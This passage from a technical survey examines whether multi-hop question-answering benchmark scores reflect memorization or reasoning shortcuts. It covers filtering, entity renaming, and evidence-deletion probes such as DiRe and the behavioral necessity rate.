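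A stricter filter would discard a question if the model answered any of its sub-questions when asked them separately. This is easy with MuSiQue, which includes the sub-questions. But it would keep only 25 of 100 questions, mostly about obscure people and places. Questions with faulty answer keys would also make up a larger share of the test, as they probably do after HotpotQA's confidence filter.

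The filter also removes different questions depending on the model used. Suppose someone removes the 13.1% of MuSiQue questions that GPT-4o-mini answered closed-book and then tests GPT-5, which answered 25.0%. Even if GPT-5 could answer every removed question closed-book, it could still answer about 14% of the remaining questions from memory (11.9 of 86.9 percentage points). Filtering separately for each model avoids this, but then the models are tested on different questions, and those that can answer more from memory are left with more obscure ones.

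Guessing adds noise to the filter. When a model guesses on a yes-or-no question without the paragraphs, the filter discards the question if the guess is right and otherwise keeps it. The model can then guess again on the kept question with the paragraphs in view. Asking each question several times without the paragraphs, with different wording, would help distinguish answers the model knows from lucky guesses.

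### Telling the model to use only the text

The other usual remedy is to instruct the model to answer only from the paragraphs, and to abstain if they are not enough. This takes no extra work, and it favors the 2017 paragraph's "Sacramento Kings" over the more recent "Chicago Bulls".

Models don't follow such instructions reliably. Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 models questions with insufficient evidence and told them to abstain. They answered anyway in 40.0% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these answers may not have come from memory, since a model can also guess or copy a name from a related passage. By contrast, most models in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* abstained when they had no documents. This difference suggests that models detect an empty context more easily than a missing fact in a context that looks relevant.

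Kim and colleagues report much better results for their system, which uses GPT-4o-mini and checks whether the retrieved passages support an answer. They altered a condition in each of 50 MuSiQue questions so that the passages no longer answered it, and the system declined to answer 49 of them. It also declined 11 of 100 ordinary questions. But a model is unlikely to remember an answer to a newly altered question. The result shows that the system rarely accepts passages that almost answer a question, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the system would ignore an answer it knew.

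They also tried requiring the system to cite a gold document for each answer. On 634 MuSiQue questions, it scored 47.6 EM with this requirement and 47.5 without it, which they take as evidence that memory does not inflate the score. But a model could meet the requirement by remembering the answer and then citing the paragraph that agrees with it. It could pick out HotpotQA's supporting sentences the same way.

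A model that perfectly follows an instruction to answer from the paragraphs is hard to distinguish from one that ignores it, because their answers differ only when the paragraphs and the model's memory disagree. The paragraphs and memory agree for most questions about real people and places, which is the main reason to replace real names with invented ones.

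## Replacing real entities with invented ones

Researchers can make an item hard to answer from memory by swapping its real names for invented ones. They have to make the same swaps in the question, the paragraphs and the answer key so that the facts still connect.

### The Hield item with other names

In the Diamond Head item, the tournament might become the Coral Point Classic, Buddy Hield might become Marlow Tennick, and the Sacramento Kings might become the Danbridge Otters. The question becomes which team the MVP of the 2015 Coral Point Classic plays for. One paragraph identifies Tennick as the MVP, and the other identifies the Otters as his team. A model can't have learned either fact in training.

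Three swaps are not enough, however. The tournament paragraph would still contain Oklahoma's win over Harvard in Honolulu in December 2015, and a model might identify the event from its training data. Those details need replacing too, as does any mention of Hield or the Kings in the distractors.

A smaller change keeps all the names and alters one fact. For example, Hield's team in his paragraph could become the Boston Celtics, for whom he has never played.

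| Version | Tournament paragraph | Player paragraph | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hield was the MVP | Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings | Sacramento Kings |
| One fact changed | Hield was the MVP | Hield plays for the Boston Celtics | Boston Celtics |
| Everything renamed | Tennick was the MVP | Tennick plays for the Danbridge Otters | Danbridge Otters |

The version with one changed fact is difficult because the text contradicts what the model may have learned in training, and the model has to answer from the text anyway, whereas the version with everything changed is only unfamiliar. With one changed fact, the model can also complete the first hop without the text by recalling who won the award, and then needs the text only for the name of his team.

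In a third method, a program invents people and the relations between them instead of starting from a real item, then generates paragraphs and questions about this fictional world.

### Contradicting a remembered fact

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the one-fact version for single-hop questions. Their program takes a question q, its answer a and a passage c that contains the answer, and makes the change:

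(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

The new answer a′ replaces every occurrence of the original answer a in the passage, which gives the new passage c′. In one example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan", so "Taiwan" becomes the right answer to the question of whom the US fought in World War I.

They then looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If p_o is the share for which it still gives the original answer and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is:

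M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 15 of 100 such questions, the substitute to 45, and something else to the other 40. Its memorization ratio is 15/(15 + 45), or 25%. The other 40 answers don't affect the ratio, although they are most of the errors.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, an older Google model. After training on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, its rate of giving the substitute answer rarely exceeded 50%. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and up to 75% after training on a set of news questions. The memorization ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

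Many answers matched neither the passage nor the original answer. Substitution may have caused some of these errors by damaging the passage. When Longpre and colleagues had people grade a sample, 84% of the substitutes from the main method fit the passage grammatically, compared with 98% of the original answers. People picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) also notes that substitution can make a passage ungrammatical, which can lower scores by itself.

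How often a model returns to the original answer also depends on how much of the context still supports it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) varied the share of passages that contained the substitute. On questions whose answers were absent from the training data, the model gave the original answer 67% of the time when a quarter of the passages had been changed, and never when all of them had. In a distractor-setting item, a single unaltered paragraph that names Hield's real team could therefore make the original answer much more likely, because the context would then support two answers.

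### Rewriting the paragraphs with a language model

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to multi-hop questions in *MRKE*, a benchmark renamed CofCA in a later version of the paper. They used GPT models to replace names, noun phrases and synonyms in 300 HotpotQA items, then translate the text into Chinese and back. People checked the grammar and searched the internet to make sure the new "facts" did not already appear there. GPT-4 then wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each rewritten text.

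GPT-4 scored 69.9 EM on 300 HotpotQA questions and 53.1 on the new two-hop questions. o1-preview scored 72.2 and 59.4. Wu and colleagues conclude that the HotpotQA scores are inflated, possibly because the models rely on memory.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, object that the two scores come from different questions about different evidence, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. Some of the new questions do look harder for reasons unrelated to memory. One asks where the "Blue Falls Empire" is located "and what products are it responsible for importing", which is two questions in one and poorly suited to exact-match grading.

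Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison on another 300 HotpotQA passages, all with two-hop questions. They tested the models on the original passages, again after replacing the names and phrases, and again after paraphrasing. The table gives the EM scores.

| Model | Original passages | Names and phrases replaced | Also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.35 | 71.55 | 68.18 |
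| GPT-4 | 71.35 | 65.62 | 63.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.58 | 60.74 | 57.94 |

Replacing the real entities lowered GPT-4's score by 5.7 points, about a third of the 16.8-point gap in the main comparison. Paraphrasing lowered it by another 2.1 points. The real names were already gone, so the loss of remembered facts is unlikely to explain this second drop. Rewriting may have made the passages harder to use, and it may have had the same effect in the first stage.

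CRiT-QA, the dataset by Yun and colleagues, keeps MuSiQue's questions and changes only the answers. A language model first turns each question's list of sub-questions into a chain of subject–relation–object triples. It replaces every object with an invented one, which it uses as the subject of the next hop. It then rewrites the gold paragraphs to match and adds a short paragraph for every new hop in the competing chains.

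If we replaced the entities in the Hield item this way, the question would still name the Diamond Head Classic, but the MVP would be Marlow Tennick and his team the Danbridge Otters. The first hop would contradict memory, because the tournament is real and Hield won the award, while the second would only be unfamiliar. A drop in scores on CRiT-QA can therefore reflect both conflict with memory and unfamiliarity.

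Yun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the context, and added the difficulties one at a time.

| What the model gets besides the question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, EM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, EM | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 59.08 | 73.99 | 34.96 | 47.36 |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs | 50.86 | 62.02 | 24.77 | 31.18 |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs and competing chains | 47.74 | 57.33 | 19.30 | 25.20 |
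| Nothing | 0.00 | 1.74 | 0.00 | 1.27 |

We would expect the zeros in the last row, since a model can't remember a newly invented answer. The design also keeps partial recall from helping, which an ordinary closed-book filter can't do. A model that remembers Hield as the MVP gains nothing from it, because the rewritten paragraphs give no team for him.

Yun and colleagues attribute Gemini's 8.2-point drop on the rewritten paragraphs to the difficulty of overriding memorized facts. Differences in wording are unlikely to account for it, because F1 fell even further. Flawed rewriting is harder to rule out because the pipeline is fully automatic, and a paragraph that omits a link or keeps part of an old fact would make the question unanswerable or ambiguous. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the generated text may have artifacts, but their concern is that stylistic cues could help models find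 the answer.

The paper's "MuSiQue" scores match the scores for gold paragraphs alone, so its main comparison with CRiT-QA is between contexts without distractors and contexts with them. The invented entities can explain only part of the difference in scores.

The paper reports two scores for Gemini on the full version of CRiT-QA, 47.74 and 44.27, and the lower is probably correct. Gemini scored 44.89 on two-hop questions, 45.13 on three-hop and 40.74 on four-hop. These are all below 47.74, so their average must be too. If the lower score is correct, the competing chains lowered Gemini's score by nearly as much as the rewriting did.

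### Giving every question a renamed twin

MemoReason answers the objection to CofCA by asking the same questions about real and invented entities. Tighidet and colleagues marked every name, number and date in 100 documents on famous topics, mostly from Wikipedia. A program then replaced these to produce ten fictitious variants of each document. Hand-checked rules kept the variants coherent by requiring, for example, that injuries and deaths add up to total casualties and that events stay in order.

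Each document has 12 questions. Some ask for a stated fact, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or another kind of inference. For example, one question asks how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" and the formation of its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council". The document dates these events to 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, rules and questions, and 15 people reviewed them. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed human intervention, which suggests that datasets generated without human review may contain many faulty items.

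MemoReason does not test the distractor setting, because it gives a model one document with no distractors and never requires the model to combine facts from different paragraphs. It can show whether familiar content helps a model answer from a text, but not how much familiarity contributes to a HotpotQA score.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents, with overall drops of 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 78% more errors. The largest reported drop was 15.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 24.8), for one small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on one class of question. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities, the drops were much more uniform, between 6.5 and 8.1 points for every model.

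Most of this drop may have little to do with reasoning. The nine models lost an average of 5.5 points on questions whose changed answers the document states outright, compared with 7.2 on the reasoning questions. If we take the first figure as the drop caused by answering from an unfamiliar text, reasoning accounts for less than 2 points.

### Whether the models were recalling the answers

Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. When a model got a reasoning question wrong in the fictitious version, its answer was the correct answer to the real version between 1.0% and 3.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main way these models fail.

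This is good evidence about the wrong answers, but less so about the right ones. Suppose a model can work out 90 of 100 answers from the text and remembers 5 of the other 10. It scores 95 with real names and 90 after the renaming. It could give any wrong answer to those five renamed questions, because it doesn't associate the invented name Marlow Tennick with the Sacramento Kings. Recall would explain the entire drop, even though the model never gave a remembered answer in the renamed version.

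Tighidet and colleagues partly address this in a further experiment with four models. They kept the real names and replaced only the numbers and dates, so the names could still prompt the model to recall the old facts. The rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%. We would expect it to be higher if models often fell back on memory when they failed to work out an answer. However, the experiment covers only numbers and dates, and a model is less likely to have memorized the number of years between two events than a basketball player's team.

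### Building a fictional world

Changing any real fact can create contradictions elsewhere. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025. This would also require editing Beethoven's article, because Beethoven might have met Mozart in 1787.

PhantomWiki avoids this by generating its people, articles and questions. A program creates family trees, connects people at random as friends, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then writes the articles by filling in fixed sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." Gong and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles, but it introduced factual errors. A second program combines question templates into questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The articles record only immediate family, so finding the nephew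 takes two steps, first to a sibling and then to the sibling's son.

The answers come from Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction, which returns everyone who fits the description and so avoids the incomplete answer keys that affect some MuSiQue questions. Entity-type matching is also much less useful than in HotpotQA. Every article gives a job and a hobby, so a model that looks for somebody's job in a world of 50 people finds 50 candidates.

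In the simplest test, the model gets all the articles at once. This resembles a distractor setting, since the articles irrelevant to a question act as distractors. The articles average about 160 tokens (words or word fragments), so a world of 50 people takes roughly 8,000 tokens. Scores fell as questions required more steps and as the world grew.

PhantomWiki has no real-world version for comparison. This doesn't matter for measuring how well a model combines facts it can't remember, but it makes low scores hard to interpret. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that a model may fail on invented material because the reasoning is too hard or because it lacks background knowledge it normally uses. They also consider fixed sentences like PhantomWiki's too simple to represent realistic documents.

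One benchmark has a real and an invented version of the same world, both based on 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata. The invented version renames entities consistently, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote articles for the invented world, and a program then put the real names back to create the real version. The two versions are otherwise the same, including any clumsy or incomplete paragraphs the model wrote.

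Gu and colleagues then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions with two to four hops and measured the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is a model's score with real names, and P_S is its score with invented ones. Without any documents, the six models scored about 20 F1 on the questions with real names and close to 0 on those with invented names.

One of their conditions is an ordinary distractor setting, in which the model gets ten documents, two to four of them gold and the rest distractors. In this setting the advantage of real names disappeared, and the models did as well or better with invented ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names can hurt because remembered facts interfere with reading.

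Models also did better with real names when they worked from documents found by a search system. When the system searched only once, the gap was slightly larger than in the closed-book test. Gu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the search, which found fewer of the right documents in the invented world. A gap in the open-domain setting is therefore weak evidence that memory inflates scores in the distractor setting.

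The results of SynthWorlds and MemoReason seem to conflict on whether familiar names help a model that already has the text. One possible reason is that MemoReason's real documents are existing articles, which the models may have read almost word for word in training, while SynthWorlds' documents were new even in the version with real names. If familiar wording explains MemoReason's result, it could also raise HotpotQA scores, because HotpotQA uses original Wikipedia text too. In other ways SynthWorlds is closer to HotpotQA, with distractors and questions that need several documents. A test that compared original Wikipedia paragraphs with carefully renamed copies, with distractors in both versions, would help settle this.

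### Why a score might drop

Several things change when researchers rename an item, and any of them could lower the score. Each calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The model can no longer use remembered facts | Questions whose facts the model knew, against questions whose facts it didn't know |
| The text contradicts remembered facts | One changed fact, against complete renaming |
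| The invented names are hard to process | Invented names, against real names that are just as unfamiliar |
| The rewriting introduced mistakes | People's accuracy on the original items, against their accuracy on the rewritten ones |
| The new questions are harder | The same questions in both versions |

It is fairly easy to compare questions whose facts a model knew with questions whose facts it didn't. Suppose replacing real names with invented ones lowers the model's score from 95 to 85 on the first group and from 85 to 79 on the second. The second drop can't come from losing the use of memorized facts. If unfamiliar names and rewriting lower both scores by similar amounts, they account for about 6 of the 10 points lost in the first group, and the loss of memorized facts accounts for the other 4.

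MemoReason includes a rough version of this test. Tighidet and colleagues checked whether the performance of one model, OLMo 3 7B Think, dropped more on documents whose names were more common in its training data. They found no clear relationship, but a name's frequency only roughly indicates which facts a model has learned about the entity.

One study separated the effect of contradictions from that of unfamiliarity by replacing only some of the entities, so that real and invented facts appeared together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real documents, 91.88% with 80% of the entities replaced, and 92.30% with all of them replaced. Five of the other six models tested this way also scored slightly higher with all entities replaced than with 80%, by less than a point. Contradictions may lower scores somewhat further, but most of the drop remains when everything is fictitious and there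 is little left to contradict.

The effect of odd names is less clear. If they made a document hard to read, scores should also fall on questions whose answers stay the same after the renaming. On reasoning questions of this kind, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. This result also fits poorly with the memory explanation, because a model that had been recalling those answers should have done worse after the renaming. However, the questions whose answers change are not the same questions as those whose answers stay the same, so the difference in results may not come from the renaming.

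SynthWorlds has the strongest design for guarding against flawed rewriting, because both versions share the same sentences. MemoReason relies on rules and human review. CRiT-QA compares original paragraphs with rewritten ones, so its drop in performance could come from memory, conflict between memory and the text, unfamiliar names or mistakes in the rewriting. To help narrow down the cause, researchers could have people answer a sample of the rewritten questions, as Longpre and colleagues did with their altered passages.

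A drop of zero is also ambiguous, because a model might remember the answers to some questions with real names and be misled by memory on others, and the two effects could cancel out. The score on the renamed items is easier to interpret than the drop. If a model answers 85% of well-made renamed items correctly, those answers can't have come from remembered facts about the entities, even if it relied on such facts for the original items.

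### Shortcuts that survive renaming

Renaming entities helps rule out answering from memory (Premise 1), but it does not make every gold paragraph necessary (Premise 2). Entity-type matching works as well with an invented name like Marlow Tennick as with a real one like Buddy Hield, and yes-or-no questions remain just as easy to guess.

In REALHOP, Tao and colleagues combine entity replacement with a direct test for shortcuts. They delete the evidence for one hop and check whether the model can still answer.

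## Deleting evidence to test whether each step was needed

Another way to look for shortcuts is to delete some of the evidence and ask the same question again. Suppose a model answers the Diamond Head question correctly when given all ten paragraphs. If it still answers "Sacramento Kings" after the tournament paragraph is deleted, it did not need that paragraph, even though the benchmark labels it as gold. If the answer is now wrong, something in the deleted paragraph affected the answer.

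This test has the advantage of working on any model. Min and colleagues showed that shortcuts exist by building a model that could not combine paragraphs, but their result does not measure how much a model that can combine them relies on the evidence for each hop.

### The DiRe probe

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, used deletion to measure disconnected reasoning (DiRe for short), which means answering without using the result of one hop to carry out another. For a two-hop question, their probe works as follows:

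1. Delete the first gold paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, delete the second one, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the more confident answer and compare it with the key.

Neither context contains both gold paragraphs, so the model cannot have connected them. In the Diamond Head item, a model might answer "Sacramento Kings" with high confidence when the tournament paragraph is missing and "Oklahoma" with low confidence when the Hield paragraph is missing. The probe keeps the more confident answer, "Sacramento Kings", and counts the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

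There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide k gold paragraphs into two groups, or three ways for three paragraphs and seven for four. The probe tests every division and keeps the best score, because one successful division is enough to show that a shortcut exists.

For each question, Trivedi and colleagues then take the lower of the model's probe score and its ordinary score, so the model gets no credit on the probe for a question it missed with the full context. The average of these lower scores across all questions is the part of the model's ordinary score that disconnected reasoning could explain.

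XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, and disconnected reasoning could explain all but 17.5 of those points. Yang and colleagues' much simpler 2018 system scored about 12 points lower but had roughly the same number of points that disconnected reasoning couldn't explain. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that most of the progress between the two systems came from better disconnected reasoning.

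A model trained only on complete contexts might behave strangely when a paragraph is missing, so they repeated the probe after training the models on 1% and 5% of its items. The results barely changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the ordinary test, as we would expect from a model that never connects paragraphs.

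Still, the 17.5 points are closer to a lower bound on how much XLNet combined facts than to an estimate, because a model that can answer with a paragraph missing may still connect the two paragraphs when it has both. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the probe unfairly penalizes a model that connects facts correctly but already knows one of them.

Researchers can also use the probe to measure a dataset, by training a strong model on the contexts with deletions and seeing how well it does. In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues report scores of 68.8 for HotpotQA, 63.4 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 37.8 for MuSiQue, and conclude that MuSiQue is much harder to cheat on.

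With complete contexts, the same type of model scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, so disconnected reasoning reached about 80% of the full score on both datasets. MuSiQue was harder for this model whether or not evidence was missing, so the low probe score alone does not show that a larger share of correct answers on MuSiQue required connected reasoning.

### The behavioral necessity rate

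Tao and colleagues use a simpler measure in REALHOP. They take the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context, delete the evidence for one hop at a time, and record how often the answer becomes wrong. They call the result the behavioral necessity rate (BNR):

BNR = (1/|I⁺|) · Σᵢ (1/|Hᵢ|) · Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

I⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full context, and Hᵢ is the set of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 otherwise.

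Here is an example with three questions that a model answered correctly with the full context:

| Question | Hops | Deletions that make the answer wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The BNR is (1/2 + 0 + 1)/3, or 50%. It averages within each question first so that long questions don't count more than short ones. Pooling all the deletions would give 43%, since three of the seven made an answer wrong.

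A BNR of 50% is possible even when fewer than half the questions needed every hop. In the example, only question C did. A model could even get 50% on two-hop questions without ever combining two facts. Suppose it answers every question by entity-type matching. Deleting the paragraph with the answer always makes it fail, and deleting the other paragraph never does, so every question has a rate of 1/2. Under the DiRe probe, this model's entire score would count as disconnected reasoning.

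More generally, if the BNR on a set of two-hop questions is B, the share of questions that needed both hops is at most B and at least 2B − 1 (or zero, if that is negative).

### What current models can do without

Tao and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. As a control, they also deleted a similar amount of background text instead of evidence. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. The first two columns cover all questions, while BNR covers only those a model answered correctly with the full context.

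| Benchmark | Correct after deleting background | Correct after deleting one hop's evidence | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors (Bhuiya and colleagues) | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

On HotpotQA, correct answers stayed correct after about five of every six deletions, so at most 16.6% of the questions these models got right needed the evidence for both hops. This fits the earlier finding that students lost only five F1 points when one gold paragraph was missing.

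The two benchmarks with harder distractors have much higher rates, so their distractors seem to block some shortcuts. But the Plausible Distractors items are two-hop questions, and 48.9% is about what a model that always matched entity types would get.

The differences among the first three benchmarks are harder to interpret, partly because Tao and colleagues did not delete the same amount of text in each. They deleted a whole gold paragraph in MuSiQue, but in the other two they deleted only the supporting sentences from one article. In the Diamond Head item, that would remove the sentence naming Hield as MVP but leave the rest of the tournament paragraph, which might still help a model.

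Guessing also lowers the rate. If a model needs both articles to compare two people but picks one person at random when an article is missing, it will be right half the time. About half of 2WikiMultihopQA consists of such questions, so guessing could lower a BNR of 100% to about 75%, but it cannot explain a BNR of 17%.

### Controls for the deletion itself

Removing text can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. The context becomes shorter, the remaining paragraphs change position, and the model may answer a borderline question differently just because the prompt has changed.

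On MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues therefore deleted background text from outside the gold paragraphs, matching its length to that of the deleted gold paragraph to within five tokens or 5%, whichever was larger. The models kept 96.6% to 97.8% of their correct answers after this deletion, but only 73.4% to 76.3% after losing a gold paragraph. General instability may account for about 3 of the 27.4 points of BNR, and the rest is specific to the gold paragraphs. The control matches how much text was deleted but not where, because the background text could come from several places in the context.

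In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave GPT-5.2 five retrieved passages for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, then either removed one passage or, as a further control, replaced it with one that did not support the answer. Accuracy fell from 69% to 48% after removal and to 49% after replacement. The similar drops suggest that accuracy fell because evidence was missing, not because the prompt was shorter.

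GPT-5.2 lost a larger share of its accuracy than the three models in REALHOP lost on HotpotQA, but it did not necessarily rely more on the evidence in general. Whenever possible, Jain and Vedam removed a gold passage that the model had just cited as one it used, which makes a large drop more likely.

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, matched the deletions more tightly. They deleted one supporting sentence from a HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA paragraph and, separately, a non-supporting sentence of exactly the same token length from the same paragraph. In 63% to 78% of cases in their development data, neither deletion changed the answer. The models were small (1.5 to 14 billion parameters), and many of the unchanged answers may have been wrong before the deletions.

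But even two deletions of equal length can differ in how relevant the deleted text is to the question. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell complete MuSiQue contexts from ones with a hop removed. It used only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, and scored 0.922 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gold paragraphs share more words with the question than background text does, so deleting one makes the context look less relevant. A model might decline to answer for that reason, without detecting which fact is missing.

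Han and colleagues instead break the chain by changing a name. In the Diamond Head item, this would mean replacing "Buddy Hield" with another name in the player paragraph only. The tournament paragraph would still name Hield as MVP, but no paragraph would give his team. For the control, they change the name in both paragraphs, so the chain stays intact. The surface classifier scored only 0.568 on contexts with the chain broken this way.

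Changing names creates a different problem, because the edited text can look unnatural. On HotpotQA, a program that scored each passage separately, using only how probable it was as English text, distinguished the original contexts from the broken ones almost perfectly (0.997). The systems Han and colleagues were testing, which judge whether a context is sufficient, could exploit that clue directly. The clue is less useful to a model that only has to answer the question, but every way of removing a fact also changes something else.

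### Rebuilding questions so that every hop matters

Tao and colleagues also rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make each hop necessary. In their example, the question leads from a man to his son, then to a manuscript the son wrote, and then to the museum that displays it.

The entities first get invented names. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, his son's manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and the North Museum becomes the Harbor Museum. A language model then writes sentences that state the new facts, such as "Evan Hale's son, Liam Hale, wrote Winter Letters", and inserts them into the original gold paragraphs. The old text stays in place and still describes the real entities, so the renaming is only partial.

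Some hops are then split into two pieces of evidence. For example, the sentence placing *Winter Letters* in the Harbor Museum is replaced by two sentences, one listing the manuscript as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue and the other placing entry E7 on display at the Harbor Museum. A model has to connect both to complete the hop.

Finally, Tao and colleagues add competing chains. For example, Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which the West Museum displays. A model that looks for any manuscript in a museum now finds two, and must check which author is the son. Every hop has at least one complete "strict" competing chain, which departs from the question at exactly that hop. They also add "flexible" chains, which may depart at a later hop and are sometimes incomplete.

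Programs and language models check the new items for missing facts, ambiguous names and unintended correct answers. Tao and colleagues did not use the deletion results to decide which items to keep, so they did not select for a high BNR. Two people reviewed 100 sampled items, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. The other two items each had a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing.

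On the rebuilt questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. No question has more than four hops, so any question with an unneeded hop has a BNR of at most 75%. For the average to reach 94.4%, at least 78% of the correctly answered questions must have needed the evidence for every hop.

The rebuilt questions were also harder, and the models answered 68.5% to 83.5% of them correctly with the full context. BNR might therefore have risen only because the models now missed the questions they had been answering by shortcuts. To check, Tao and colleagues looked only at questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, and BNR still rose by 67 to 70 percentage points.

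When the models got a rebuilt question wrong with all the evidence present, about two thirds of their answers exactly matched the end of a competing chain. In the illustration, that answer would be "West Museum".

The same procedure worked on 81 questions from FRAMES, a set of questions linked to Wikipedia articles, raising BNR from about 7% to about 89%. The starting figure was probably so low partly because of leftover text. For the original versions, Tao and colleagues deleted the quoted evidence for a hop and some other mentions of the same connection, but the articles could be up to 24,000 characters long, and the remaining text may still have supported the answer.

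### What raised the rate

Tao and colleagues tested the changes separately on 73 of the MuSiQue questions. They measured accuracy for the three current models and six earlier ones, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but measured BNR only for the current models because the earlier ones answered too few of the rebuilt questions correctly.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
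|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten gold evidence | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With flexible competitors | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With strict competing chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both kinds | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The earlier models lost 46 points of accuracy, mostly because they followed competing chains. They could usually follow a chain of invented facts, but often followed the wrong one when several were available.

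The current models lost only 12 points, while their BNR almost quadrupled. They still answered most questions correctly when every hop mattered, so their low BNR of 23.3% on the standard benchmarks reflects the questions more than the models' ability to combine facts.

In the table, 76.7% of deletions on the original questions left the answer correct, counting each question equally. Rewriting the gold evidence with invented names reduced this to 42.1%, and adding both kinds of competitors reduced it to 8.7%. On a simple reading, memory accounts for about 35 percentage points, shortcuts for about 33, and something else for the remaining 9.

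I would not rely on this split, partly because a model may be able to answer the same question either from memory or by a shortcut. Its answer would then stay correct after the renaming and become wrong only when the competitors are added, so the simple reading would attribute it to the shortcut alone. If this were true of half the 33 points, memory would have been available for about 51 of the 77 points, rather than 35.

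The experiment has no condition that adds the competing chains before changing the names, which would help show how much the effects of the two changes overlap. The Plausible Distractors items come closest, since they combine real-world questions with competing chains. Their BNR of 48.9% is 32 points higher than HotpotQA's, which suggests that competing chains make a large difference even when models can use memory. But the two samples contain different questions, so this comparison is only a rough check.

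Another reason is that rewriting the evidence not only blocks memory but also splits some facts in two and makes any leftover text about the real entities useless for answering the new question. Some of the 35 points may come from those changes.

The effect of the competitors is also ambiguous. Suppose a model correctly combines all the facts when it has them, but picks the only remaining museum when one fact is missing. Without competitors, that fallback gives the right answer, so the deletion seems not to matter. With a second museum in the text, the same fallback often gives the wrong answer, so BNR goes up even though the model still answers the complete question in the same way.

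The sample is also small, with 73 questions and 191 gold paragraphs, though all three models show much the same pattern.

### Why an answer can survive

Even without memory or shortcuts, a model may still answer correctly after a supporting paragraph is deleted if the remaining text repeats the deleted fact. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which genre of music both Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie sing. Deleting the paragraph on Diffie leaves a distractor that is about one of his songs and describes him as a country musician, so a model can still combine two facts from the context.

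To see how common this is, Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check one randomly chosen distractor for each of 115 HotpotQA questions. Only two of the distractors (1.7%) could replace a gold paragraph. But each question has eight distractors, so if the same rate holds for all of them, about 13% of questions have a replacement somewhere in the context. The true figure could be much lower or higher, because this estimate is based on only two cases.

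Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted cases in which models answered correctly although the context was insufficient. Some were guesses on questions with yes-or-no answers or two options. In others, the model filled a gap between fragments of the context. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described that title as a video game and stated that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it did not connect the game to Mickey's series. A model can easily infer the connection from the game's title.

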